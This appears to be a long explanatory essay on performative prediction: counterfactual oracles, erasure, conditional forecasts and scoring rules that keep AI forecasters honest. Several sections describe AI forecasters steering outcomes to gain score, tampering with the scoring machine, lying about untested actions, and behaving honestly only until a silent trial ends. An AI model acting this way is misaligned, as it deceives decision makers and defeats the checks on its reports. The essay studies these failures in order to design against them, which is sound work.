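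Medical statisticians have studied the same trade-off in scores that predict a patient's risk of illness. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes a holdout set, a group of patients whom doctors treat without the score. A larger group makes the next version of the score more accurate but leaves more patients without one. The paper gives methods for choosing the group's size and demonstrates them on a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

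A simple case gives a rough idea of how many forecasts to hide. Suppose hiding each of n forecasts causes a loss of c, and each of the remaining N − n readers bears a loss of a/n because the model has only n examples to learn from. The total loss, cn + (N − n)a/n, is smallest when n = √(aN/c). A service with a hundred times as many questions should therefore hide only ten times as many forecasts, so the scheme suits large services better than small ones.

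### A forecast for a world without the forecast

Heitzig objects that the counterfactual answer describes the wrong world for anyone who reads it, because it is based on the premise that nobody will. In the petrol example, the oracle publishes 45%, motorists react, and the true probability becomes 54%. A fuel company that relied on the published figure would send too few tankers.

How much this matters depends on what readers want to know. The officials in the epidemic example need to know whether an outbreak will happen if they do nothing, and the oracle's answer of 100% would give them that information. But Heitzig's founder wants to know how her company will do after investors have read the answer, and the oracle's forecast doesn't cover that case.

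Operators who have measured the response function could correct the figure from 45% to 54%, but publishing the correction would change the probability again, and further corrections would lead to the fixed point at 60%. Heitzig's own proposal is a rule that gives an interval. For simple questions like this one, and under a mild assumption about how people react to ranges, the interval runs from the probability without a forecast to the fixed point, or from 45% to 60% for petrol.

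Another answer is to leave published forecasts out of training altogether. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training a model only on a fixed set of data and never using the results of its published forecasts to reward it or to choose between versions of it. The model treats publication as an action and predicts what would follow from it. If several forecasts would be correct once published, a separate program picks one by explicit rules that people can audit. If no forecast would be correct once published, the program can pick one that comes close.

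This design doesn't require hiding any answers, and its forecasts describe the world readers live in. But somebody has to write the rules for choosing between a forecast that a bank will probably survive and one that it will probably fail. Bengio and colleagues support the design with theorems that rest on assumptions about training, and they haven't yet shown that a trained model behaves as they intend.

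An easier alternative to erasure is to ask the model to suppose that its answer will be deleted, without ever deleting one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests such questions, together with a second copy of the system that judges whether showing people the answer would cause harm. The paper also notes that if the supposition contradicts everything in the training data, any probability can count as a valid answer. Real erasures avoid this problem because the supposition is true about 1% of the time, and the operators can check the answers in those cases.

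Even a real erasure may not show what would happen in a world without forecasts. Motorists who are used to a weekly forecast may find its absence alarming and fill their tanks. Similarly, *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that an oracle's answers become harder to interpret if people routinely turn to a second oracle when the first one's screen is blank. Rubi and Johannes suggest replacing the oracle with a simpler one that gives a fixed set of probabilities. The petrol company could publish last year's average whenever a forecast is erased. Its system would then predict what happens when people see last year's average, which is at least a familiar situation.

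### Questions that nobody can score in time

The operators must be able to observe the outcome while the answer stays hidden. This is easy for petrol shortages next week and impractical for the climate in 2100. The method also fails when the outcome depends on someone using the answer. If the question is which of ten new drugs will cure a disease, and no doctor tries the drug named in the hidden answer, nobody finds out whether the answer was right.

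Operators can keep to short-term questions and hope that a system that forecasts honestly over weeks will also do so over decades, but erasure doesn't guarantee this. For questions about untried actions, they need conditional forecasts, which give a separate probability of the outcome under each action.

The outcome must also come from a source that the forecast can't influence. If an official who has seen the hidden forecast decides whether a few dry pumps count as a shortage, the forecast can affect its own score.

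### Several oracles at once

Hiding one forecast achieves little if people can read another one. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each have a counterfactual oracle for semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts what prices would be if its own forecast were hidden, but people would still read the other oracle's forecast.

In the petrol example, suppose two companies forecast shortages in the same region, and motorists who can see only one forecast react to it as before. When the first company's forecast is hidden and the second company publishes b, the true probability is 0.36 + 0.4b, so this is the first oracle's best forecast. Likewise, the second oracle's best forecast is 0.36 + 0.4a when the first company publishes a. Leaving aside the rare weeks when both are hidden, the only pair that satisfies both conditions is 60% and 60%. Two counterfactual oracles therefore forecast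 the fixed point, whereas one alone would have forecast 45%.

Neither oracle would improve its score by moving its forecast on to 80%, because neither can affect the outcomes it is scored on. But the oracles could still settle on a harmful fixed point, such as a 90% forecast of the bank run.

The problem can be worse when a single system has many users. If the operator hides a currency forecast from only one of the 2,000 pension funds in the earlier example, the other 1,999 still get the same answer and act on it, so the hidden copy scores nearly the same as a published forecast would. An operator who used that score to choose between versions of the model would reward steering almost as much as if nothing had been hidden. To avoid this, the operator has to hide the answer from all 2,000 funds at once, which yields only one scored question.

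Repeated questions cause a similar leak. Rubi and Johannes expect that operators who get no answer will ask again in other words, and the second answer will then influence the outcome used to score the first. The remedy is to make one draw per event instead of one per question. Competing companies could also share a draw, if they agreed to it, so that all their forecasts for a region are withheld in the same week. Rubi and Johannes conclude that avoiding fixed points entirely would take an oracle that predicts a world where oracles can't exist. Nobody knows how to train one, because the training would need outcomes from such a world.

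### Tampering with the score

In the discussion below Wei Dai's post, Alex Turner objected that the score comes from a physical machine, and that a capable system might find a way to alter it. Wei Dai replied that the risk seemed much smaller if the machine only stores the answer and measures its distance from an outcome recorded independently. Christiano added that ordinary training by gradient descent wouldn't push a model towards tampering, but he worried that a model might come out of training with a tendency to tamper anyway.

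Wei Dai explains why this is hard to rule out. A model that aims to match the outcome and a model that aims for a good recorded score behave identically until one of them has a chance to tamper with the scoring machine. Even the first isn't quite safe, because it could try to change the outcome to match its answer. Developers would need a model that treats the outcome as beyond its influence even when it isn't, which Wei Dai calls "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

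This danger is remote if the forecaster can only return a number. It is more serious if the forecaster can run programs or use the internet while it works on its answer. In that case, the operators should keep the stored forecasts and the record of outcomes on computers that the forecaster can't reach.

Even without interfering with the scoring, a model may also fail to respond to erasure as intended. If the operators never hide answers to their most important questions, training doesn't cover those questions, and the model could learn to forecast differently on them. Erasure is also a weak deterrent for a model with another reason to influence readers. At an erasure rate of 1%, forecasting 80% instead of 45% lowers its expected score by only about 0.0012 per question. The tests in the previous section are therefore still useful. In the published cases, a model that had learned the scheme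 properly would answer 45% whichever bonus the evaluator offered.

### Sealed forecasts

Hospitals already use a simple method related to erasure. In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, an AI system makes predictions about real patients, but the doctors treating them can't see its output. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes such a trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, where a model predicted on admission how long each child would stay. The researchers stored its predictions for 1,052 admissions in the first half of 2024 where clinicians couldn't see them, and compared them with the actual stays.

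Sealed forecasts measure how accurate a system is on new cases that it has no influence on. *The silent trial* shows how much this can differ from accuracy on old data. It describes a model developed to detect blocked kidneys in infants. The model's score was the probability that it ranked a randomly chosen affected infant above an unaffected one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. It scored 0.90 in development and 0.50 in the silent trial. Among other differences, the patients' ages and the format of the images had changed. After corrections, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent data.

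A silent trial can't show what happens when people start using the forecasts. *High Time for Pathology AI* argues that silent use of systems that examine tissue samples can test their diagnoses and technical reliability, but can't establish that they save pathologists time. *AI as an intervention* therefore treats silent trials as a step before randomised trials, which measure what happens to patients.

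A silent trial isn't a good test for steering either. Nobody reads any of the answers, so a system that recognised the trial could forecast honestly until it ended. With erasure, the system can't tell whether people will read its answer, because it answers before the draw.

### Withheld advice and delayed publication

Once a system is in use, operators can withhold its advice from a random sample of cases. This is erasure in practice, and Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues' holdout set works the same way if the hospital chooses the patients at random. Suppose a score identifies patients with a 30% risk of an emergency, and the treatment their doctors then give them halves the risk. A model retrained on these patients will put their risk at 15%. If doctors stop giving the treatment as a result, the risk returns to 30%. Patients in the holdout set, whom doctors treat without seeing the score, show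 what the risk is without its influence. By comparing the two groups, the hospital can also find out whether the advice helped.

Delayed publication hides every forecast, but only until readers can no longer affect the event. An election forecaster, for example, could wait until the polls close. It could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its forecast beforehand, a short code that doesn't reveal the forecast but lets anyone check later that it wasn't changed. This method measures accuracy without the forecasts' influence, on every question instead of 1% of them, and outsiders can check the result. It suits a competition between forecasters better than an advisory service, since nobody can act on the forecasts. It also fails if even one influential person sees them early. If a bank showed its currency forecasts only to its own traders, their trades would still move the currency.

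### When withholding advice is wrong

Patients lose nothing in a silent trial of a new system if they would not otherwise have had its advice. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that hospital governance teams in Britain's National Health Service were able to approve a silent, or "shadow mode", trial as a service evaluation because it left patients' care unchanged. In the United States, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, such studies typically qualify for a faster ethics review, though the reviewers must still decide whether the system counts as a medical device.

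Withholding advice that people already rely on is harder to justify. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that a hospital may be justified in withholding predictions without consent if the predicted outcome won't cause immediate serious harm and the patients aren't vulnerable. By that standard, a hospital could withhold a forecast of how long patients will stay, but not an alarm for a fast-moving infection. A weather service also shouldn't randomly withhold hurricane warnings to check its accuracy.

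The paper also points out that the patients whom a missing score would harm most are usually those whom an inaccurate score would harm most, so the case for a holdout set is strongest for the same patients for whom it is hardest to accept. Asking for volunteers avoids some of the ethical problems, but volunteers may differ from other patients, and a score based on them could mislead doctors about everyone else.

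When everyone needs advice, operators can show people the old version's forecasts and hide the new version's. Scoring the hidden forecasts then measures how well the new version predicts outcomes when people rely on the old one.

Operators also have to decide in advance what to do if a hidden forecast reveals an emergency. A doctor who sees a hidden forecast of a likely tumour can't reasonably ignore it. But if someone reads the hidden forecasts and acts on the alarming ones, the system's answers affect the outcomes used to score it, and it could again improve its score by steering those outcomes. Operators can keep the remaining scores sound by having a separate safety monitor read the forecasts for a random share of cases and by leaving all of those cases out of the scoring, alarming or not.

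## Asking for a forecast under each possible action

A forecast that assumes nobody will read it describes a situation its readers are not in. If a forecast affects an event only through somebody's decision, the operators can avoid this problem by asking for a separate forecast for each action the decision maker might take. Boeken and colleagues give the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which forecasts temperatures under several scenarios of future pollution. A government that reads these forecasts may change its policy, but this affects only which scenario occurs, not the temperature to expect under each one.

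### When the effect disappears

Conditional forecasts can be correct in the epidemic example, where no single forecast could be. The forecaster says that an outbreak is certain without social distancing and impossible with it. The officials impose distancing, no outbreak follows, and both forecasts are right. Boeken (2026), in *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction*, gives a less extreme example, where an outbreak has an 80% probability without intervention and a 25% probability with it. If the officials intervene whenever a single forecast exceeds 50%, no single forecast is correct, but the two conditional forecasts are correct whatever the officials do.

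Asking for a forecast under each possible action works under two conditions. The forecast must affect the outcome only through the action, and no hidden cause can affect both the action and the outcome.

The petrol forecast from the earlier sections shows how the first condition can fail. Suppose the government can send extra tankers to a region, and the forecaster gives the probability of a shortage with and without them. Motorists read the forecasts too. If the figure for "no tankers" is alarming, they fill their tanks, and a shortage without tankers becomes more likely. A separate forecast for each combination of tankers and panic buying would not solve this, because nobody decides how much panic buying there will be. The government would need a forecast of that too, and motorists would react to it. For a bank run, the method is nearly useless, because the depositors' withdrawals are the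 run. Conditional forecasts work much better for events that depend on one identifiable decision maker than for events that depend on a crowd.

Suppose refinery workers are about to strike in half the regions, and only the government knows which. Without extra tankers, shortages occur in 80% of the strike regions and 20% of the others. If the forecaster says that tankers work well, the government sends them to the strike regions, and shortages occur in 20% of the regions that get none. If the forecaster says that tankers are useless, the government sends none, and shortages occur in 50% of all regions. The correct forecast for "no tankers" therefore depends on what the forecaster said about tankers. The government can fix this by telling the forecaster where the strikes will be, so that it can give separate forecasts for regions with and without one.

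Suppose an evaluator knows only which things influence which, and not how strongly. Boeken and colleagues prove that the two conditions are then both necessary and sufficient to guarantee exactly one correct set of forecasts. If the conditions fail, some pattern of influence that fits the evaluator's knowledge leaves no correct set. A correct set may still exist in a particular case, as it did for the single petrol forecast at 60%, but the evaluator can't count on it.

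Forecasting under each action also makes retraining much simpler. A model that published single forecasts of the epidemic kept swinging between 0% and 100% as its developers retrained it, without ever settling. Boeken and colleagues show that one round of retraining is enough if the developers instead fit a forecast for each action to the outcomes that followed that action. This works only if every action has some chance of being taken, because an action that nobody ever takes leaves no outcomes to learn from.

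### A false forecast that nobody tests

Conditional forecasts stop the forecaster from changing the outcome of any given action, but the forecaster can still change which action the decision maker takes. The computer scientists Othman and Sandholm described the resulting problem in 2010.

In their example, an action can succeed or fail, and the decision maker takes whichever action has the higher forecast of success. Suppose the decision maker is a ministry choosing which of two literacy programmes to fund. Programme one has a 50% chance of meeting its target, and programme two has 25%. If the forecaster reports both numbers honestly, the ministry funds programme one and the expected Brier loss is 0.25.

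The forecaster does better by reporting 20% for programme one and 25% for programme two. The ministry then funds programme two, and the expected loss is

0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875.

The lie halves the ministry's chance of success, and no outcome can reveal it. The ministry funds programme two, for which the forecast was exactly right, and never learns how programme one would have done. If the forecaster did this a hundred times, its record would show a hundred forecasts of 25% followed by about 25 successes.

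The incentive to lie comes from the unpredictability term of the Brier score, which is larger for an event with a 50% chance than for one with a 25% chance. With two actions, this forecaster gains by lying whenever the two chances of success add up to less than 100%. It therefore gains by lying when both actions are long shots, but not when the chances are 80% and 60%, because the better action is then also the more predictable one. If the event is something to avoid, the forecaster gains by lying when the two probabilities add up to more than 100%. In Boeken's version of the epidemic they add up to 105%, so the forecaster gains slightly. If it says that an outbreak is 85% likely with intervention, the officials do nothing. Its expected loss then falls from 0.1875 to 0.16, while the probability of an outbreak rises from 25% to 80%.

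The conflict can be much worse when there are more possible outcomes. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a choice between the best action, which could lead to any of several equally likely outcomes, and an action that is certain to end badly. A forecaster rewarded according to the Brier score always recommends the bad action, because it can predict that action's result perfectly.

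A different payment scheme can give the forecaster the opposite incentive. In a decision market, traders bet on the result of each possible action, and bets on actions not taken are void. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager who uses such a market to choose between two software developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B 80%. An expert believes the true chances are 70% and 80%. The market pays experts for improving its forecasts, and this expert can improve only A's. If the manager hires B, the expert earns nothing. So the expert pushes B's figure below 70%, the manager hires A, and the expert collects the reward for correcting A's figure. The expert has a reason to lie even though B is both the better and the more predictable choice.

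### Why no ordinary score prevents it

Othman and Sandholm proved that this problem isn't limited to the Brier score. According to Hudson's summary of their result, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can ensure that a single forecaster reveals the best action to a decision maker who takes the action that looks best. With two outcomes, any strictly proper rule of this kind gives honest forecasts a higher expected score the further they are from 50%, so the forecaster prefers an action with a 25% chance of success to one with a 50% chance, while the ministry prefers the opposite. Removing the conflict would require a rule that rewards success, and someone would then have to specify which outcomes count as success.

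Boeken and colleagues extend the result to other scoring rules and other ways of deciding. They consider rules that score only the forecast for the action taken and give honest forecasts a better expected score for some events than for others. For every such rule, they construct a way of deciding that makes the forecaster misreport even the forecast that will be scored.

Suppose the ministry funds programme two only if the forecast is at least 40% for programme two and at most 40% for programme one. The forecaster then does better by reporting 40% for both than by reporting honestly. The ministry funds programme two, and the forecaster's expected loss is 0.21 instead of 0.25, even though the forecast for programme two is 15 points too high. Any organisation that requires a minimum chance of success before it approves a project gives its forecaster a similar reason to exaggerate.

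Occasional random choices don't by themselves remove the incentive to report falsely. Boeken and colleagues let the decision maker choose evenly at random in a third of cases and follow the 40% rule in the rest. The honest report then has an expected loss of about 0.24, compared with about 0.22 for the false report.

### What each repair does to the lie

Researchers have proposed three main fixes for a single forecaster. The next table applies them to the literacy programmes and shows the expected gain from reporting 20% and 25% instead of 50% and 25%. In the table, p is the forecast for the action taken, y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and π is the probability that the ministry takes that action. A higher score is better. The ministry always funds the programme with the higher forecast, except in the rows with random choice, where it does so 90% of the time and funds the other programme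 10% of the time.

| Payment rule | Score | Gain from the false report |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | −(p − y)² | +0.06 |
| Brier score, random choice | −(p − y)² | +0.04 |
| Weighted Brier score, random choice | −(p − y)²/π | −0.09 |
| Share of the result | y | −0.25 |
| Share plus a small accuracy reward | y + 0.2 × (1 − (p − y)²) | −0.24 |
| Error only | minus the estimated (p − f)² | 0 |
| Error only, random choice | minus the estimated (p − f)² | −0.009 |

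In the last two rows, f is the true probability of success under the action taken, which the ministry has to estimate from repeated outcomes.

### Choosing at random and weighting the score

Chen and colleagues' repair requires the decision maker to choose at random, giving every action at least a small chance, and to divide the score by the chance of the action it took. This is called inverse-probability weighting. An action with a 10% chance gets tested only a tenth as often as one that is certain, but each test counts ten times as much. In the expected score, the probabilities cancel:

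Σ π(a) × S(a)/π(a) = Σ S(a),

where S(a) is the expected score of the forecast for action a when the decision maker takes it. The forecaster does as well as if the ministry had funded both programmes and scored both forecasts, so it has nothing to gain by changing the ministry's choice.

With unweighted Brier scores, the forecaster in this example would gain from some false report unless the ministry funded the less favoured programme more than about 38% of the time. Weighting the scores lowers that threshold, in theory, to any chance above zero. Chen and colleagues prove that no decision market can give strict incentives for honesty if some action has no chance of being taken.

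If the ministry gives an action a 1% chance and then takes it, the score is multiplied by 100, so small chances can lead to large payments. Under Chen and colleagues' rule for staying within a budget, the chance of each action must be at least its largest possible unweighted payment divided by the budget. With ten actions, unweighted payments of up to $1,000 and a budget of $100,000, each action needs a chance of at least 1%, which leaves up to 91% for the favourite. An AI system doesn't need money, but rare and enormous scores are a poor training signal. Hudson notes that arbitrarily small probabilities require arbitrarily large amounts of training data.

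The more serious problem is that people won't keep to the scheme. Chen and colleagues admit that a manager who risks hiring the slower developer for the sake of good incentives is "simply not credible". If the forecaster expects the manager to ignore a draw that selects the less favoured action, that action has no real chance of being taken, and the incentive to lie returns. The decision maker also has to know exactly how likely each action is to be chosen. A committee that sometimes overrules its advisor can't easily say whether it does so 5% or 10% of the time, and Boeken and colleagues say it is unclear whether estimated probabilities could be used without biasing the score.

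### Paying the forecaster a share of the result

Oesterheld and Conitzer instead assume that the decision maker will always take the recommended action. They give the forecaster shares in the decision maker's success. If each share pays $1 when the funded programme meets its target, the forecaster's expected payoff is higher if the ministry funds programme one.

A fixed number of shares gives the forecaster no reason to state an accurate probability. It earns the same whether it reports 50% and 25% or 90% and 10%, because the ministry funds programme one either way. Oesterheld and Conitzer's solution is to sell the shares at rising prices. Suppose the first share costs one cent, the second two cents, and so on. A forecaster that recommends programme one buys shares until the price reaches 50 cents and expects a profit of $12.25. If it recommended programme two, it would stop at 25 cents and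 expect $3. The price at which it stops reveals its forecast, and it still earns more by recommending the better programme. As a formula, the score for a forecast p is proportional to

p × y − p²/2.

This resembles the ticket market that matches the Brier score, except that under Oesterheld and Conitzer's rule nobody can profit from failure. The Brier score also rewards a forecaster for being confident that a project will fail, which is how programme two became attractive. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the ban on profiting from failure is also necessary with several experts, if any of them might turn out to have decisive information, so a market of this kind can't allow short-selling.

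The forecaster has a reason to be honest about only one number, the expected value of the recommended action to the decision maker. That number determines the whole forecast only when there are two possible outcomes. Suppose a programme might succeed, fail or cause a scandal. The ministry wants to know the probability of a scandal, but Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no rule can strictly reward accuracy about that probability and still guarantee a good recommendation whatever the forecaster believes. Any such reward would sometimes lead the forecaster to recommend a programme because it was easy to predict.

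Boeken and colleagues get around this by assuming that the decision maker knows a little more. Suppose the best action is better than any other by more than some amount Δ, where the decision maker's utility runs from 0 to 1. The forecaster's score is then

utility + Δ × accuracy,

where accuracy is a strictly proper score that also runs from 0 to 1. The accuracy term is too small to make a worse action worthwhile, but it is enough to make the forecaster honest about the action it recommends. The literacy programmes differ by 0.25, so any Δ below that is safe.

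Under this rule, the decision maker loses fairly little by overestimating the gap. With two outcomes and a Brier score, an honest forecaster's expected accuracy is never below 0.75, so lying can raise it by at most 0.25. The forecaster will therefore never give up more than a quarter of Δ in expected utility. If Δ is 0.04, the ministry might choose a programme whose chance of success is one percentage point below the best. But an accuracy reward this small may have little effect on a forecaster if accurate forecasts take a lot of effort.

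Both versions need a measure of success that the decision maker is willing to be judged by. Hudson objects that people often struggle to specify what they want, and that the method can fail if an outcome changes the decision maker's preferences or prevents them from reporting honestly. A ministry that pays for literacy test scores may get a recommendation for the programme that coaches children for the test. An AI that only makes predictions was appealing partly because nobody had to give it a goal in the world, but this payment rule gives it one.

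### Scoring the error under each action

The third repair scores only the error, so the forecaster no longer gains when the ministry takes an action whose outcome is easy to predict. Boeken and colleagues use the same estimate as for single forecasts, but calculate it separately for each action and then average over all the cases. An honest forecaster has an expected error of zero whichever action the ministry takes.

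A forecaster that lies about programme one scores as well as an honest one if the ministry then never funds that programme. The rule removes the reward for lying but adds no penalty, so the forecaster has no preference between honesty and a lie, which is not very reassuring. Boeken makes the more general point that a forecast can be correct for the action taken and still lead to a harmful choice.

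Random choice adds the missing penalty for lying. If the ministry randomly funds the less favoured programme in 10% of cases, it finds out that programme one succeeds half the time, not 20% of the time as the forecaster claimed. The ministry doesn't need to know the probability of each choice or divide by it, so the payments stay small, but the penalty is small too. In the table, the lie lowers the forecaster's expected score by 0.009, a tenth of the reduction under the weighted score.

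The ministry also needs enough cases, because the estimate requires at least two outcomes for each action tried. If the ministry makes 20 decisions with a 10% chance of choosing the less favoured programme each time, there is a 39% chance that it will choose that programme fewer than twice. The estimates are also noisy. Suppose the forecaster says 70% for a programme that succeeds half the time, and the ministry tries it in batches of ten. The estimated error averages 0.04 but has a standard deviation of 0.07 between batches, so the ministry needs about 14 batches to distinguish the average clearly from zero. Boeken and colleagues prove that the incentive is right on average for any sample large enough to give an estimate, but this is reassuring only if the forecaster aims to do well on average.

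### Advisors with interests of their own

All three repairs assume that the forecaster cares only about its score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) considers an expert who also has preferences over the decision maker's choices, and develops scoring rules that account for those preferences. Designing such a rule requires some knowledge of what the expert wants.

Even under a good scoring rule, a small interest in which programme is funded can be enough to give a forecaster reason to lie. Under the weighted Brier score, a forecaster who wants the ministry to favour programme two loses the least expected score by reporting about 37.5% for both programmes, with programme two a fraction higher. This lowers the forecaster's expected score by only 0.03 and raises the chance that the ministry funds programme two from 10% to 90%, so an interest in programme two worth about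 0.04 makes the lie worthwhile. A commercial AI advisor could have such an interest if its developer also sold one of the programmes.

Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, gives a general condition under which honest advice survives:

γ > D + 2Lε.

Here γ is what the advisor loses in score by lying, and D is the most it could gain from changing the decision. The last term covers advisors that can influence the record used to score them. The symbol ε measures how far the advisor's report can shift the probabilities of the record's possible contents, and L is how much the advisor's payment depends on the record.

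If the ministry doubles all its payments, γ doubles and D stays the same, so a large enough payment outweighs any fixed interest in the decision. But L also doubles, so higher pay doesn't help against an advisor that can influence its own evaluation. The advisor might have that influence if the official who judges the literacy programme has read its confident report. The ministry has to use a measure of success that the report can't affect.

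### One-off and repeated decisions

For a one-off policy choice, error-only scoring is impossible because there is only one outcome. Weighted scoring needs only one draw, but the government must follow it. Giving programme two a 10% chance lowers the ministry's expected rate of success only from 50% to 47.5%, but few governments would carry out the worse national policy if the draw selected it. The remaining option is to reward the forecaster with a share of the result, which works if the government can define success in advance and measure it independently. The government should add the accuracy reward only if it is confident that the options differ by more than some known amount. No outcome will ever test the forecasts for the options it rejects, so it should seek a second opinion when a promising option gets a surprisingly low forecast.

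A ministry has more options when it makes the same kind of decision many times. If hundreds of towns each need a literacy programme, it can choose the programme at random for a tenth of them and learn something useful even if it doesn't score the forecaster. Weighted scoring is the natural choice when a computer makes the draw and records the exact probabilities, and an occasional bad decision is acceptable. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) applies it to learning agents in problems where a system repeatedly chooses an action and receives only the result of that action. Error-only scoring with some random choice suits a ministry that can't make very large payments or doesn't know its own probabilities, provided it tries each action many times in similar cases.

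Choosing actions at random is hard to defend when a bad action could kill someone, however often the decision recurs. Giving the forecaster a share of the result avoids random choice, but only works if the decision maker can define success. When neither method is acceptable, Hudson proposes zero-sum scoring of several forecasters, which needs no random choices and no measure of success.

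## Making forecasters compete

Under Hudson's zero-sum scoring, the ministry from the previous section asks at least two forecasters about both literacy programmes. It scores each one on its forecast for the programme it funds, then subtracts the average score of the others. With n forecasters, forecaster i receives

S_i = s(p_i, y) − (1/(n − 1)) × Σ s(p_j, y),

where the sum runs over the other forecasters, p_i is forecaster i's probability of success for the funded programme, y is the outcome, and s is a proper score such as the Brier score with a minus sign.

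A single forecaster gained by steering the ministry towards the more predictable programme, which lowered the unpredictability term of its Brier loss. With two forecasters, the term falls by the same amount for both, so it disappears when the ministry subtracts one score from the other. Making the outcome harder to predict gains nothing either. If q is the true chance of success, the first forecaster's expected score is

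(p₂ − q)² − (p₁ − q)²,

which depends only on whose error is smaller.

### How a rival profits from a false report

The ministry also needs a rule for combining forecasts that disagree. In Hudson's main version, the ministry believes the most favourable forecast for each action and takes the action that looks best. The 2024 preprint calls this rule "optimistic". The next table applies it to the literacy programmes. Both forecasters know the programmes' true chances, which are 50% and 25%. Each pair of numbers gives the forecasts for programmes one and two.

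| First forecaster | Second forecaster | Ministry funds | First's expected score | Second's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 25% | 50%, 25% | One | 0 | 0 |
| 20%, 25% | 20%, 25% | Two | 0 | 0 |
| 20%, 25% | 50%, 25% | One | −0.09 | +0.09 |
| 50%, 60% | 50%, 60% | Two | 0 | 0 |
| 50%, 60% | 50%, 25% | Two | −0.1225 | +0.1225 |

If both forecasters tell the same lie, reporting 20% for programme one and 25% for programme two, neither gains from it, and either can do better by correcting it. If the second forecaster instead reports 50% for programme one, the ministry funds that programme, and the first forecaster is scored on its 20%.

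Exaggeration fails for a different reason. If both forecasters give programme two a 60% chance, the second forecaster can lower its forecast to 25% without changing the decision, because the ministry still believes the first. The ministry still chooses badly, but a forecaster that expects its rival to forecast less than 60% has no reason to forecast 60% itself.

Hudson's example is an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death exceeds 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and 20% with it. A single forecaster scores best by saying exactly 70%, so the patient gets no extra care and will probably die. Asking for a forecast under each action doesn't help, because the forecaster can say that the risk is 95% with extra care and 90% without. Its expected Brier loss is then 0.09, compared with 0.16 if it had been honest. But if a rival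 honestly reports a 20% risk with extra care, the patient is treated, and the rival's expected loss is lower than the dishonest forecaster's by 0.75², or about 0.56.

### What the theorem guarantees

A set of reports is an equilibrium if no forecaster can improve its expected score by changing its report while the others keep theirs. Hudson proves that if there are two or more forecasters and they all know the true probabilities, then in every equilibrium the decision maker takes its preferred action and every forecaster is honest about that action. Othman and Sandholm showed that this result is impossible with one forecaster and a symmetric score.

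The proof starts with a forecaster who is honest about every action. Its expected score can't be below zero, because no rival can be more accurate than the truth. The scores add up to zero, so in equilibrium every forecaster's expected score is exactly zero. If the ministry were taking the wrong action, or someone were misreporting the right one, at least one forecaster could raise its expected score above zero by making a correction like those in the table, so the reports would not be an equilibrium.

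The forecasters are honest about every possible outcome of the chosen action, so the ministry would also learn the probability of a scandal. The ministry only has to know which forecast it prefers, and doesn't need to assign a numerical value to success to pay the forecasters.

The guarantee is weaker for rejected actions. Forecasters can't gain by lying about them, but they can lie within limits without being penalised. In the literacy example, the forecasters could put programme two anywhere between 0% and 50%. If its true chance had been 40%, they would have had to stay between 30% and 50%, because a rival could otherwise gain by reporting just over 50% and getting the programme funded. The logarithmic score is stricter about extreme forecasts, and with a true chance of 25% it would rule out any below about 8%.

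The ministry can get honest forecasts for more actions by sometimes choosing at random. With a single forecaster, Chen and colleagues' scheme had to give every action, however bad, some chance of being chosen. Hudson shows that with competing forecasters, under mild conditions, the ministry can limit the random choice to actions it would find acceptable if it knew the truth. It also doesn't have to divide the scores by the actions' probabilities of being chosen.

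### When the ministry averages the forecasts

A ministry that receives conflicting forecasts may not want to ignore the less favourable one. With two forecasters, it can use the average of their forecasts, provided it ranks gambles consistently, as anyone who maximises expected utility does.

With more forecasters, averaging can leave a shared lie in place. Suppose six forecasters all say 0% for programme one and 25% for programme two. One forecaster acting alone can raise the average for programme one to at most 16.7% and lower the average for programme two to no less than 20.8%. The ministry still funds programme two, so no forecaster gains by being the only one to tell the truth. Hudson's preprint proposes two solutions. If groups of forecasters can change their reports together, five of them can expose the sixth. Alternatively, the ministry can occasionally leave a random forecaster out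 of the average.

Under another rule, the ministry always picks an action about which the forecasters disagree, if there is one. This makes honesty strictly best for every action, including those the ministry rejects. The rule would work badly in practice, because the difference between forecasts of 50.0% and 50.1% could decide which programme gets the money.

### Why paying two forecasters separately doesn't work

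Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes, actions and forecasters alike, only zero-sum rules can give this guarantee whatever the decision maker's preferences. The designer may still add to each forecaster's score an amount that depends only on the rivals' reports, since the forecaster can't affect it.

Hiring a second forecaster is therefore not enough. Suppose the ministry pays each forecaster according to its own Brier score, and both report 20% for programme one and 25% for programme two. If one of them tells the truth about programme one, its expected loss rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Neither has an incentive to correct the lie, so the ministry gets the same false forecast from two independent advisors. Hudson concludes that a designer is unlikely to create an incentive for honesty by accident.

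Forecasting tournaments already use a similar score. Mantic's *Background* gives the formula for Metaculus's "Peer score" as a forecaster's logarithmic score minus the average for the whole field on the same question. Including the forecaster in that average only shrinks the score by a constant factor. But the formula applies to one forecast of one event, so experience with it doesn't show how well forecasters would compete when predicting the results of actions that nobody takes.

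### Actions that leave something open

A forecaster can still influence what people do if the listed actions are vague. Hudson imagines a diner who asks about restaurants without saying which dish they would order. The forecaster can then affect what the diner orders, for example by predicting that the diner won't enjoy an expensive dish.

Describing each action in full may produce an enormous list, but the diner doesn't need a forecast for every item. The diner can split the list in half, ask how the meal will turn out if the final choice comes from each half, and repeat with the better half. Choosing among 1,024 meals this way takes ten comparisons, and Hudson proves that the procedure preserves the incentives. A diner with a good predictor can first ask which meal they will end up choosing, then compare that meal with all the others as a group.

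### Training with and without a competitor

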